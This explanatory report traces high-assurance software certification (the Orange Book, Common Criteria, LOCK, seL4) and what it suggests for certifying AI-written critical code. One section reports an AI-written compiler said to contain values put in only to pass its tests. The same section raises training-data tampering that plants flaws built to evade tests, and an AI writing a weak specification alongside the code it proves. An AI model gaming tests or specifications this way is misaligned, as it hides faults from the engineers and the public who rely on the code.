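# High-assurance certification and its lessons for AI-written critical code

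## What is high-assurance certification, and why is it proposed for AI-written code?

High assurance is confidence in software based on unusually strong evidence, often including mathematical proof. Certification is a formal decision by an authority that a product or system meets stated requirements. For about fifty years, governments have combined the two where a software fault could kill people or expose secrets, for instance in flight controls, reactor shutdown systems and military computers. Much of that history involves three sets of rules. The Orange Book, published by the US Defense Department in 1983, set criteria for grading the security of computer systems. It was later replaced by Common Criteria, the international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products. DO-178C is the guidance aviation authorities use to judge the software in civil aircraft.

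AI systems now write a good part of the world's new software, and some computer scientists and companies want evidence of the same strength for that code, at least where it runs something critical. The code is ordinary software, such as a pump controller, written by an AI system. Neural networks running inside a product are a different problem, outside the scope of this report.

### The parts of a certification regime

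High-assurance certification has the same basic parts in every industry. The requirement states what the software must do or must never do. The assurance level sets how much evidence the developer must provide. In aviation, the level depends on the worst thing a fault could cause, so Level A applies to software whose failure could bring down the aircraft. Common Criteria has seven levels, EAL1 to EAL7, and calls for mathematical proof only near the top. The developer then assembles the evidence: design documents, test results, review records and sometimes proofs. An examiner checks this evidence in a step called evaluation. Finally, an authority decides whether the evidence is good enough and, if so, signs the certificate.

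The examiner and the authority can be the same body. Under the Orange Book, the US government's own evaluators examined systems. Under Common Criteria, the vendor usually hires a commercial laboratory, and a national agency signs the certificate. Aviation regulators let the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking on the regulator's behalf, an arrangement known as delegation.

A certificate is also limited in scope. Under Common Criteria, it covers only the target of evaluation, meaning the part of the product that the laboratory examined, in a stated configuration. A customer who switches on a feature outside that target is running uncertified software, even though the product has a certificate.

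### Testing and proof

Test results make up much of the evidence in most regimes. Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a design or program satisfies its specification, gives evidence of another kind, and a very small program is enough to see the difference. Suppose that a controller in a water plant receives requests to open a valve by some whole number of percent, and that the pipe behind the valve can take an opening of at most 80. A short function forces every request into the safe range:

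```
function clamp(x):
    if x < 0:   return 0
    if x > 80:  return 80
    return x
```

A specification is a precise statement of what the software must do or must never do. Here it could require that, for every whole number x, the result lie between 0 and 80 and no other number in that range be closer to x.

Suppose three tests run the function with the inputs −5, 50 and 200, and it correctly returns 0, 50 and 80. These tests show only that the function handles those three requests correctly, out of the 4,294,967,296 that a 32-bit number can express. If the programmer had typed `x > 100` instead of `x > 80` in the second line, all three tests would still pass, but a request for 90 would open the valve to 90. A good tester would catch this mistake by also trying 80 and 81, since programmers often make errors at boundaries, but this approach depends on the tester guessing where the mistake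 is.

The proof goes through the program case by case. If x is below 0, the function returns 0, which is in the range, and every other number in the range is further from x. If x is above 80, the function returns 80, and the same reasoning applies. Otherwise x is already in the range, and the function returns x itself. Every whole number falls under one of these cases, so the specification holds for all of them. The same argument fails for the mistyped program in the last case, where x is only known to lie between 0 and 100, and the program gives wrong results for exactly the requests from 81 to 100. A proof checker, a small program such as the core of Lean or Isabelle, confirms each step mechanically, so nobody has to take the argument on trust.

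A computer could test this function on all 4.3 billion inputs in seconds. But a function with two 64-bit inputs has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ input combinations, too many for any computer to test, while a proof by cases might be hardly longer than before. Real systems have far more possible inputs. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza et al., 2025), a survey of software failures and the case for formal verification, describes a bug in Amazon's DynamoDB database that got past extensive design reviews, code reviews and testing. Amazon's engineers concluded that formal methods find design bugs that no other technique they knew of would find.

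Still, the proof shows only that the program meets its specification. If the engineers had specified only that the result must lie between 0 and 80, a function that always returned 0 would pass, and the valve would never open. The limit of 80 could also be wrong. If the pipe can take only 60, it could burst even though the proof is valid. Such errors happen in practice. In 2018 it emerged that many older women in England had never received their last invitation to breast cancer screening, and officials estimated that between 135 and 270 of them may have had their lives shortened. Bernardi and colleagues note that the final report traced the failure to a mismatch between how the national specification expressed age and how the IT system defined it. A proof that the system followed its own definition of age would still have succeeded.

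A program can also behave differently when it runs than a proof about it assumes. Bernardi and colleagues give a factorial function in two programming languages, OCaml and Haskell, with code that differs only in one symbol that means the same thing in both. For the factorial of 30, Haskell returns the correct 33-digit answer, but OCaml returns 458793068007522304 because its ordinary whole numbers have a fixed size and wrap round when they overflow. A proof that treats numbers as unlimited therefore holds for the Haskell program but not the OCaml one. Even a proof that gets the arithmetic right assumes that the compiler correctly translates the program into machine instructions, that the processor executes those instructions faithfully, and that the valve moves when the controller signals it to. The compiler and the processor belong to the trusted computing base (TCB), the part of a system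 that must work correctly for its security to hold, which proof can shrink but not eliminate.

### How much code AI writes

Estimates of how much code AI writes depend heavily on the source and what it counts. The highest figures come from companies that build the AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the result, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*.

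The share is lower outside the AI laboratories. In early 2026 DX, a company that measures software teams, asked developers at more than 500 organisations how much of their merged code they believed AI had written, and their average guess was about 30%.

The newest figures come from GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), the yearly report of the largest code-hosting platform, and are based on platform records rather than opinions. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, writes that more than 40% of the pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or refuse) opened in September 2026 began as AI agents' drafts, up from 17% in March. The figure counts proposals, not lines of code, and GitHub treats it as a minimum because it leaves out agents the company could not detect. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source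 software code* (2026) gives a much smaller share for one million critical open-source repositories, 10% in May 2026, up from 2% the previous October.

The evidence is thinner for power grids and factories. RunSafe Security, which sells protection for embedded software (the software inside devices), surveyed a little over 200 specialists in the US, the UK and Germany. Landon (2025) reported the results in December 2025 in *AI Is Accelerating Embedded Software Development*. Of these specialists, 83.5% had put AI-generated code into production systems, and 73% rated the cybersecurity risk as moderate or higher, according to Smart Industry's *AI is well out of experimental stages and into embedded operational reality*. The devices control power grids, medical equipment, vehicles and industrial plants, according to Help Net Security's *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software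 development*. These numbers strongly suggest that AI-written code is already in critical infrastructure, but they don't show how much of it there is or what it does there. A routine that formats log files would count the same as one that trips a breaker. The survey is also a year old, and the agents' share on GitHub more than doubled in six months of that year.

Evidence on the quality of AI-written code is mixed. *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company Veracode tracked more than 100 models for a year and found that the pass rate of their code on its security tests stayed at 56%. Veracode sells code scanning, so it has a reason to worry people. Anthropic, which has an interest in reassuring them, considers Claude's code roughly as good as its engineers' own. AI World found that maintainers were rejecting a smaller share of agents'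 contributions than before.

The case for formal assurance holds even if AI code is no worse than human code, provided there is more of it than people can check. There is better evidence for this than for AI code being worse. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events from 718 firms, using differences in when firms adopted AI tools to separate the tools' effect from other trends. Coding agents raised productivity in writing code, but review held up part of the gain. Reviews took longer, reviewers commented more, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Anthropic expects the same bottleneck in its own work if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

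### The call for proof, and the doubts

Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, makes the fullest argument for proof as the solution in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (February 2026). He starts from the same imbalance between writing and checking. Heartbleed, a single human error in the OpenSSL encryption library, went unnoticed through two years of code review, and AI produces code much faster than people do. He argues that more tests won't close the gap, because an AI system can fit its code to the tests. His example is a 100,000-line compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000, and which, he writes, contains values put in just to satisfy the test suite. In the valve example, that would be a function with the right answers for −5, 50 and 200 built in and nonsense for everything else. Someone who had tampered with the AI's training data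 could also plant flaws designed to evade the tests.

A proof covers every input, and a checker of a few thousand lines can confirm it, so nobody needs to trust the AI that wrote either the code or the proof. Writing proofs by hand took too much work for this to become normal practice. De Moura thinks AI has changed that, and cites an AI agent's machine-checked proof about a version of the compression library zlib.

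He has a commercial interest because he recommends his own platform, Lean, though he adds that something better would serve as well. Galois, which sells formal verification, makes much the same case in *AI + formal methods*. Bernardi and colleagues, academics in the field with less commercial interest, also lend support by quoting a White House report that recommends formal methods as a way to eliminate whole classes of bugs.

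De Moura goes too far when he writes that a proof can't be gamed. The valve function that always returns 0 can be proved correct if the specification is weak enough, and an AI system that writes both the specification and the program could produce such a pair, by accident or otherwise. Someone who knows what the valve is for has to read the specification. De Moura partly concedes this when he asks who decides what "correct" means for a medical device or a voting machine. He also acknowledges that zlib is simpler than a database engine or a distributed system.

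Other doubts about proving programs correct predate AI-written code. In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, discuss it and use it, and that nobody would do this for long, dull proofs about programs. Proof checkers answer much of that complaint as it applies to the proof, but people still need to read the specification. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer objected that one can prove things about an abstract program but not about a physical machine. A proof about the clamp function, for example, would not prove how the actual valve behaves.

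The cost of formal verification can also quickly become prohibitive outside the most critical systems, as Galois concedes. Bernardi and colleagues report that most of their students don't see why the mathematics is worth the trouble. They admit that the benefit is hard to measure, because when verification works, someone fixes the bug and no failure follows that could be counted.

Neither De Moura nor Galois proposes to make proof compulsory. De Moura imagines developers choosing verified components freely, the way they now choose open-source libraries. A legal requirement for critical infrastructure would be a bigger step. Older certification regimes are useful precedents because they imposed similar demands on human programmers, and their results can be studied. Three questions seem worth asking about each regime. The first is how much money and time it required, and whether companies accepted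 this or stayed away. The second is whether the evidence covered the system that people relied on or only a part that was easier to verify, such as the clamp function rather than the plant. The third is who controlled the checking: who wrote the specification, who chose and paid the examiner, and who could refuse to sign. De Moura sees a conflict of interest wherever one vendor supplies both the AI that writes the code and the tool that verifies it. A vendor that hires the laboratory examining its product has a milder version of the same conflict, and that arrangement has been routine under Common Criteria for decades.

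## Why did so few companies build the secure computers the Orange Book asked for?

Few companies built more secure computers, even though Orange Book evaluations were free to vendors and the US military, the computer industry's most important customer, had said for years that it needed such machines.

### One computer, several clearances

Military agencies used to run classified jobs one at a time on a computer in a locked vault. In the 1960s time-sharing let many people use one machine at once, so its memory could hold secrets that only some of them were cleared to see. Steven Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* describes two Air Force organisations that wanted to work this way by about 1970. The Military Airlift Command, whose flights were mostly unclassified, wanted to handle its occasional secret missions on a mainframe that people with no clearance also used. A Pentagon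 data centre wanted programmers with Secret clearances to write models that analysts would then run on Top Secret data.

No system of the time could do this safely. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) reports that teams sent to break into existing systems always succeeded. The Pentagon therefore kept separate computers for separate levels and carried tapes between them. In 1972 a panel led by the consultant James Anderson estimated that the lack of a better solution cost the Air Force $100 million a year. The panel proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, protects itself against tampering, and is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The software that implements it is called the security kernel. If the kernel works, an enemy could in theory write the rest of the operating system and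 still learn nothing.

### No reading up, no writing down

A kernel needs rules to enforce. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote the most influential set in the 1970s at MITRE, a research organisation that advised the Air Force. Their model deals with subjects, meaning users and the programs that run for them, and objects, such as files. Each has a level, and the levels rise from Unclassified through Confidential and Secret to Top Secret. Without its heavier notation, the core of the model is two rules:

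- A subject can read an object only if level(subject) ≥ level(object).
- While a subject can read object A, it can write to object B only if level(B) ≥ level(A).

The first rule, "no read up", already governed paper documents. The second, "no write down", guards against programs that misuse a user's access. Suppose an analyst with a Top Secret clearance runs a text editor that someone has tampered with. The editor can read whatever the analyst can read, so under the first rule alone it could quietly copy a Top Secret file into an unclassified one. The second rule blocks the copy, whatever the editor's code does. Both rules are mandatory, so users can't waive them. Under the more familiar discretionary control, a file's owner decides who else may open it.

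Bell and LaPadula also proved that if a system starts in a secure state, and every operation that changes the state follows their rules, no sequence of operations can make it insecure. An evaluator could therefore check the kernel's operations one by one instead of trying to imagine every attack. Roger Schell, the Air Force officer who sponsored the work, recalled in a 2012 oral history that he wanted a result covering all possible programs, including attacks the designers had never thought of.

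Real computers needed exceptions to these rules. The program that manages a printer has to read Top Secret files, but it also has to send unclassified pages to unclassified queues, which breaks the second rule. Designers called such programs trusted subjects and had to show separately that each one was secure. Information could also leak through covert channels, which the model didn't describe. For example, while a Top Secret program has an unclassified file open for reading, the system refuses other programs' requests to change that file. The Top Secret program can signal ones and zeros by opening and closing the file, without writing anything, and an unclassified accomplice can detect them by trying to change it. Developers could slow these channels down but not remove them all.

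### From building systems to grading products

The Air Force first tried to have a secure system built. Its Project Guardian was meant to reorganise Multics, a time-sharing system from MIT and Honeywell, around a security kernel, but the funding collapsed in 1976. In the late 1970s Stephen Walker, an official in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, pushed a different strategy, in which the government would publish criteria, vendors would build security into their ordinary products, and a government centre would grade the results. Lipner could not establish exactly where the idea came from. It was attractive because commercial products were cheaper than specially built ones, their makers maintained them, and vendors disliked evaluation less than orders to build a kernel. The centre opened at the National Security Agency (NSA) in 1981 and published the Orange Book in August 1983.

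In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Marvin Schaefer lists the systems that he and his co-authors had in mind for each class in their May 1982 draft. The table lists them alongside Lipner's count of completed evaluations.

| Class | What it added | Example in the 1982 draft | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing; for products that failed to reach a higher class | None | Not counted |
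| C1 | User login and discretionary control | Unix | 1 |
| C2 | Accountability of each individual user, with a log of security events | RACF and other add-ons for IBM mainframes | 32 |
| B1 | Labels and mandatory rules for a defined set of users and files | GCOS, a Honeywell system with security added later | 28 |
| B2 | Mandatory rules for everything, a model of the policy, a search for covert channels | Multics | 6 |
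| B3 | A core that holds only the security functions | Multics as Project Guardian would have rebuilt it | 5 |
| A1 | A formal design, with proof that it satisfies the model | SCOMP, a Honeywell minicomputer, and others | 4 |

Even A1 required proof only of the design. In the valve example, a vendor would have proved that the design keeps the opening between 0 and 80, but relied on weaker evidence that the programmer had typed 80. The drafts included a class A2 that extended proof to the code, but it was dropped in 1983 as beyond the state of the art. On one early project, highly trained specialists verified perhaps two to six lines a day. Robert Boyer and J Moore, who had built a leading theorem prover, called the official acceptance of design proof "nonsense". Peter Neumann, who had led research on a provably secure operating system, answered that code proofs are irrelevant if the specification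 is wrong, so finding design flaws would bring the quickest gains. George Jelen's *A Stab at A2 Criteria* later proposed a new top class directed at data integrity and subversion, but the government never added one.

The planners expected vendors to move up through the classes in order. A company would take its existing product through C2, add labels to reach B1, and then start on the higher classes that mattered for machines with several levels of secrets. The centre's staff called B1 "training wheels". The planners also expected commercial customers to want mandatory controls, which would spread the cost over a large market.

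Most vendors stopped at the lower Orange Book ratings. By 1990, only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, had a rating of B2 or higher. Of the 76 evaluations that Lipner counts up to 1998, 15 were at B2 or above, and only 4 of those were at A1. The number of different products was smaller, because several evaluations were of versions of SCOMP and two were of a secure version of the Xenix operating system.

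### Arguments over what the criteria meant

RACF, the draft's example for C2, received a C1 in its 1984 evaluation, the only one the centre ever awarded. Lipner remembers the dispute being about clearing old data from storage before a new file reused it, which IBM's engineers thought would slow the system too much. Schaefer, who had to hand over the certificate, remembers that IBM's customers wanted to be able to switch off the security log, also for speed. In either case, IBM, a large vendor that had followed the drafting closely, misjudged the result.

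Other disputes were about wording. The criteria for C2 required control over "named objects", and evaluators and vendors argued about whether this included the channels through which programs pass messages to each other. Even the people who had written the criteria disagreed about what they had written. An online forum for such questions collected more than 2,500 entries, and in one from 1988 "security relevant" meant "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". The centre treated its rulings as a kind of case law. Each could take from weeks to years, and Schaefer writes that they always seemed to add requirements, which became known as criteria creep.

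The amount of documentation they had to produce also surprised vendors. The Orange Book required little at C2 and B1, but by the mid-1980s evaluators insisted on detailed design documents because they couldn't understand the products without them. Vendors hired people to write them. According to Lipner, the documents were written to satisfy the evaluators, and developers did not use them to build anything.

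The Multics evaluation shows that the scrutiny also did some good. Tom Van Vleck's *B2 Security Evaluation* collects the memories of people on both sides. The B2 criteria had been written with Multics in mind, and Olin Sibert, a Multics expert on the evaluation team, was confident that the team would find no serious flaws. In 1984 the team listed 106 possible flaws, explored 84 and confirmed 70. Most were harmless, but five allowed an ordinary logged-in user to take over the whole system. All five were programming slips that Honeywell could easily fix, not design faults, so a proof of the design alone, which A1 required, would probably not have found them. Multics also lacked things that the criteria plainly required, such as a log of successful accesses and functional tests of its security features. Formal evaluation began in December 1982, the B2 rating came in September 1985, and Multics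 was cancelled as a product the following June.

### Products without buyers

SCOMP, the first system to reach A1, began as a secure communications processor for Multics. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original version and never broke even on it. When the company planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would make the market at most 5% larger than a B3 rating would, so Honeywell dropped the formal proofs. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix for the PC but gave it away to Walker's consulting company rather than keep marketing it.

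Digital Equipment went further than either before giving up. Its security kernel for the VAX line of computers was meant to run several operating systems side by side and meet the A1 standard. Work started in 1981, a prototype was running by 1984, and customers were testing the system by late 1989. The kernel had grown to almost 50,000 executable statements, compared with about 1,000 instructions in MITRE's first demonstration kernel. Digital's developers believed it could earn an A1 rating, and the customer trials went well. Lipner, the manager responsible, cancelled it in 1990 because he thought it would lose money, though some of his colleagues thought there were enough buyers. By then the hardware was slow and expensive, the system had no support for Ethernet networks, and export controls would have hampered sales even to close NATO allies. Digital was also about to offer a time-sharing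 system to customers who had largely moved to workstations.

Government customers did not insist on the upper classes either. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote a developer who saw requests for bids with strong security requirements that officials later waived or weakened. According to Schaefer, once Multics had its B2 rating, a procurement officer refused to let the Air Force require B2 or equivalent, arguing that this was anticompetitive because only one product could comply. The evaluation centre's director and most of its office chiefs wouldn't use the products it had rated.

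The centre changed course in the late 1980s with the slogan "C2 by '92". A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, and this time vendors responded. Most had their standard operating systems rated at C2, and government customers soon found it hard to buy a commercial operating system without the rating. The rush came a little after the deadline. Of the 76 evaluations across all classes, 28 finished in 1994 and 1995.

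### The wrong rules for most customers

Private companies had little use for mandatory controls because they had no security clearances for staff or classifications for files. Banks cared more about preventing unauthorised changes to data (integrity) than about confidentiality. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) points out that a computer designed for commercial security might not have qualified for an Orange Book rating, and that a vendor who added integrity features to a rated system got no credit for them.

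The rules caused trouble for military users too. In the Military Message Experiment, the Naval Research Laboratory tested a system based on Bell-LaPadula for email at several levels of classification. Lipner reports that it was almost unusable, and hard to use securely. An earlier military system, ADEPT-50, had shown similar problems during the Vietnam War. It gave each new file the highest classification of anything the user had opened in that session, and allowed access only to people who could open all of those files. Users often closed a file and then found that nobody could open it. Mandatory controls seem to have worked better in the Pentagon data centre, where everyone had some clearance and the tasks were more predictable.

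There was also doubt about the mathematics. In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory described an imaginary "System Z", which responds to any request by lowering every subject and object to the lowest security level. Anyone can then read everything, but McLean argued that Bell and LaPadula's theorem still holds, because nobody can read up or write down when everything is at the same level. Specialists dispute whether this refutes the model, but System Z has much the same flaw as the valve function that always returns 0.

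Networks then made the ratings less relevant to the machines people used. The National Research Council found in 1991 that evaluators had not examined network software on any rated computer, although many of these computers would run on networks. Connecting a rated computer to a network formally voided its evaluation. As late as 1996, the C2 rating of Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to stand-alone machines with their floppy drives disabled.

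### Which explanation holds up best?

Slow evaluation can't be the main reason. Vendors seeking a C2 rating faced the same evaluators and many of the same arguments, but they kept submitting products because government buyers expected the rating. Delay did more damage at the upper classes. Blacker, a set of network security devices built for the Defense Department, spent five years in evaluation before it received its A1 rating. The delays also shrank the market because high-assurance products reached customers late, looked outdated beside ordinary ones and sold in numbers too small to bring the price down. The move to workstations hurt Digital so badly partly because its project had already taken nine years.

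Weak demand explains more, and it was largely a result of the choice of security policy. The Orange Book's higher classes were designed for a problem that few organisations outside defence and intelligence had, and the rules were awkward even for the organisations that had it. That left the government as the main buyer, and it asked for high assurance but was still willing to buy systems with less.

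Schell's account of SACDIN, a communications system for controlling nuclear missiles, suggests that the government could have refused less secure products. In the 1970s his office asked for bids on a system with a security kernel. Contractors, especially IBM, protested that this was impossible, and the Air Force withdrew the request. Schell was told to remove every mention of a security kernel, so he had the phrase replaced throughout and left the requirements unchanged. IBM won the contract and built what he considers an A1 system. It was still running decades later, when the official responsible could find no A1 product to replace it. This is one participant's memory, and the customer was paying for a single special system, so it doesn't show that A1 products could have made money on the open market. The episode is still evidence that an industry may stop calling something impossible once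 a contract depends on it. "C2 by '92" supports the same conclusion, though C2 required far less. A requirement for AI-written code would likewise need buyers or regulators willing to reject products that don't meet it.

### The verdicts

Lipner considers the Orange Book a failure if its aim was a rich supply of high-assurance systems. In 2014 he could find only one surviving system from its upper classes, a descendant of SCOMP. He thinks the effort did more harm than good because it drew researchers and vendors into mandatory controls, formal models of them and paperwork that few customers valued. He had cancelled one of the main A1 projects for lack of a market, so his emphasis on weak demand is unsurprising, but SCOMP's sales support it.

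Schaefer lays more of the blame on how the centre carried out the plan. He regrets the vague wording, the neglected glossary and the shortage of experienced evaluators, and he thinks long, overcautious evaluations drove vendors away. He still defends the seven fixed classes, because a procurement officer can ask for B2 without being able to compare technical designs. But he also describes a drawback of fixed classes. KVM, one of the draft's examples for A1, would have received a D despite its proofs, because its kernel could not tell apart the individual users inside each virtual machine. Schaefer believes more A1 products might have appeared if the Orange Book had stated which requirements mattered most. That may be true, but Honeywell's experience gives little reason to think customers would have bought them.

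In 2004, Schaefer complained that essentially no commercial system in use offered as much protection as Multics. Schell made a similar complaint about SACDIN, and both fairly describe what customers could buy. Lipner accepts that there is a stronger case that the Orange Book made basic security normal, since most major vendors sought a C2 rating and the features it required, such as discretionary control, are now common. He leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway. Some probably would have, because RACF and its competitors were already on sale in 1982, before the criteria existed. But evaluation pushed Honeywell to add logging to Multics and tighten its checks on new code, and the government's purchasing policy gave other vendors a reason to meet the C2 standard.

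## What did formal assurance cost, and which flaws did it find?

Unusually detailed cost records for A1 methods survive from LOCK, a secure computer that the NSA's evaluation centre funded between 1987 and 1992. Because it was a government contract, the developers (first Honeywell, then its spin-off Secure Computing) had to log their hours against more than 300 separate tasks, and federal auditors checked how they logged them. Richard Smith, who joined the project in the early 1990s, later sorted the hours by type of work and found that formal assurance added 58% to the labour cost of LOCK's trusted computing base (Smith 2001, *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System*).

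### LOCK's hours

The TCB had 115,887 lines of code, almost all in C. Mathematicians wrote its security policy and design in Gypsy, a formal specification language, and used Gypsy's theorem prover to show that the design obeyed the policy. Nobody proved anything about the C code. A1 didn't require such proofs, and the code-level specifications the team tried to write became too complex for the Gypsy software of the time.

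Programmers spent 64,448 hours designing, writing and unit-testing the TCB, and the formal work took another 37,581. That is about 19 minutes of formal assurance per line, on top of 33 minutes to design, write and unit-test it. The whole project cost about $23 million for 245,041 recorded hours. At that rate, formal assurance cost very roughly $30 a line, unadjusted for inflation.

Much of LOCK's software lay outside the trusted computing base and needed no proof. Across all of LOCK's software, high assurance added 26% to the cost, including 6,582 hours spent meeting the government's rules for encryption.

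The 58% could be too high because Smith couldn't divide the cost of system-wide design and final testing between the TCB and everything else, so the base is too small. It could also be too low, since the team never finished the A1 work. They were supposed to show that the code matched the formal specifications, but did so only for LOCK's data structures and two of the TCB's services.

The prover was also hard to work with. Lemmas, intermediate results included only to help the prover complete its proofs, made up 61% of the Gypsy text. One mathematician ran three computers at once to check three proofs. Some of the team doubted that Gypsy's checking was sound, but the proofs were too long to check by hand. The team had more success with shorter proofs written for other mathematicians to read. This approach was close to the social process that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought program proofs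 could never have. However, a human reader might miss an error.

### What the money bought

The formal tasks found 68% of the known flaws in LOCK's multilevel security, the mechanism that keeps Secret data from people without clearance. Smith breaks the figure down by activity.

| Activity | Hours | Share of multilevel-security flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system specifications | 14,866 | 21% |
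| Formal specifications and lemmas | 21,635 | 25% |
| Matching specifications to code | 9,217 | 18% |
| Proofs and covert-channel analysis | 6,729 | 25% |
| Integration, testing and debugging | 27,395 | 11% |

Proof seems efficient here, since it found a quarter of the flaws in 8% of the hours, but nobody can do the proofs without first writing the formal specifications. The figures also understate how well testing can work. LOCK began as research, and formal work took priority over testing when money was short, so the team never systematically tried every kind of access between security levels. When developers ran such tests on LOCK's successor, they found numerous flaws in the multilevel mechanism.

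LOCK's successor was the Standard Mail Guard, which passed email between Secret and unclassified networks. The move to networked PCs had left LOCK, in Smith's words, "a solution looking for a problem", and Secure Computing spent about $9 million more to turn it into the mail guard. About half the development effort went into making LOCK faster and more reliable, because the formally assured version crashed too often for serious use.

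The Guard's developers recorded 1,531 flaws before its first release in 1994. Members of the assurance team studied a 90-day period in which the project found about 205 flaws. Their team found 39 of them, or 19%, although it was a third to a half the size of the testing effort. Only 24 of the 205, or 12%, concerned multilevel security. According to Smith's abstract, formal assurance could have detected 14% of the flaws. Formal methods found about half of those flaws.

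Counting flaws gives a leak of secrets the same weight as a harmless crash, which the Guard's military users wouldn't have done. Smith also can't tell how many of the security flaws testing alone would have caught. Still, most of the Guard's flaws were unrelated to the property the mathematicians were proving. In a 2013 talk, Smith compared formal assurance to a drug-sniffing dog, which finds what it is trained to look for.

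### A proof with a hole in it

The Guard also had a problem that no flaw count would show. It was built to send mail from a Secret network to an unclassified one, which the "no write down" rule forbids. The designers had a person on the Secret side review each message before it left, and they gave the mail software the privilege to bypass the rule. The formal policy exempted this software on the assumption that somebody would check it some other way. The theorem therefore held for everything except the program that moved messages out of the Secret network. Smith concedes that this made the formal analysis irrelevant. In later releases the team added rules for the Guard's own behaviour to the policy, and the proofs became more relevant to the Guard's purpose.

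LOCK never completed an A1 evaluation. The evaluation was free, but the evaluators could have demanded expensive revisions to the documents or rejected design decisions that other officials had already accepted. Secure Computing was too new and too poor to take that risk. Smith (2013), in *TCSEC*, adds that the company had expected the NSA to pay because it was the NSA's project, but the agency "weren't institutionally prepared to do that". The software was also hard to move to newer hardware. Military sites accepted the assurance documents and independent testing instead of an A1 evaluation.

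Roger Schell told Smith that LOCK's numbers were completely different from those he had seen on other A1 projects, notably Blacker, and that the LOCK team must have carried out the process wrongly. Smith disagrees and says Schell had no records to support the claim. The objection is hard to weigh without records, but it is a reason not to treat 58% as the typical cost of A1.

### Proof down to the code

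LOCK's proofs covered only the design. A team at NICTA, an Australian research centre, went further with seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that runs with full control of the processor). They finished the main proof in 2009.

The team described the kernel at three levels. An abstract specification defines what each operation does, a more detailed executable specification defines how, and the C code implements it. Using the Isabelle theorem prover, they showed that the executable specification does only what the abstract one allows, and then that the C code does only what the executable one allows. The C code therefore does only what the abstract specification allows, and most security properties that the team then proved about that short specification also hold for the code without further proof. A later proof connected the C code to the machine instructions, so users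 no longer have to trust the compiler.

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) gives the effort in person-years. The table below converts these to hours, at 1,800 per person-year, to compare them with LOCK. The projects counted lines differently, so the comparison is rough.

| | LOCK's TCB | seL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 115,887 | about 8,700 |
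| What the proof covers | Design, for multilevel security | C code, for everything in the specification |
| Writing the software | 64,448 hours | 2.2 person-years |
| Formal work | 37,581 hours | 11 person-years, or 20.5 with new tools |
| Hours per line to write | 0.56 | about 0.46 |
| Hours per line of formal work | 0.32 | about 2.3, or 4.2 with new tools |

The two teams wrote code at a similar pace, but the proof of seL4 took about seven times as many hours per line as LOCK's formal work, even excluding the time spent on new tools. A rule that required only "formal assurance" would not specify which of these two very different kinds of work the developer had to pay for.

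Klein and colleagues put seL4 at $362 a line for the kernel, the proof and the tools, about $3.1 million in all. They expected a second kernel built the same way to cost $127 a line. They cite an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 a line for EAL6 under Common Criteria, and conclude that proof is cheaper than traditional high assurance. The comparison favors seL4, because its figures cover only building and proving the kernel. *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post on seL4 team member Gernot Heiser's blog, microkerneldude, mentions a similar figure of $1,000 from the vendor Green Hills, which included evaluation and certification.

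Estimates of the extra cost over ordinary software vary even more. Klein and colleagues wrote in 2014 that seL4's approach cost about twice as much, but in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (2017) they put it at five times. The lower figure comes from comparing the 8 person-years they forecast for a second kernel with an estimated 4 for an ordinary one. The team spent 22.7 person-years on seL4 itself, nearly six times the estimate for an ordinary kernel. A 2012 article claimed 25 times, but a developer on the seL4 mailing list suggests that its writer was misled by the total of about 25 person-years often quoted at the time.

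### Bugs, assumptions and upkeep

Students using the kernel in projects and programmers starting to move it to another processor had found 16 defects before the proof of the C code began in earnest. The proof exposed another 144. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or places that someone had forgotten to update, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. In one case, the interrupt controller returned 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was waiting, but some code checked for zero instead. The earlier proof, about the design, had already led to some 500 changes in the two specifications, about half of them to fix bugs. Student projects are no substitute for a serious test programme, so these counts don't show that testing would have missed 90% of the defects.

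Unlike LOCK's theorem, the seL4 proof covers everything the specification describes, so it has no comparable gap inside the kernel's C code. However, it assumes that the hardware works as modelled, and it leaves out the processor's caches and the code that starts the machine. According to the team's website, Trustworthy Systems, the original proof covered 7,500 lines of C but not 1,200 lines of start-up code or 600 lines of assembly. The proof also doesn't rule out timing channels, through which a program can infer a secret from how long another program takes. Klein and colleagues point out that testing rests on assumptions too, because software is rarely tested on the machine where it will run.

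Each change to the kernel can also break the proof. Klein and colleagues kept the proof up to date for years and report how much work some of the changes took.

| Change | Time to build | Time to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About 1 day | 2–3 days |
| New call that combines existing ones | 1 day | Under a quarter of a person-month |
| New kind of access right, for faster replies between programs | Not given | About 1 person-year |
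| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |

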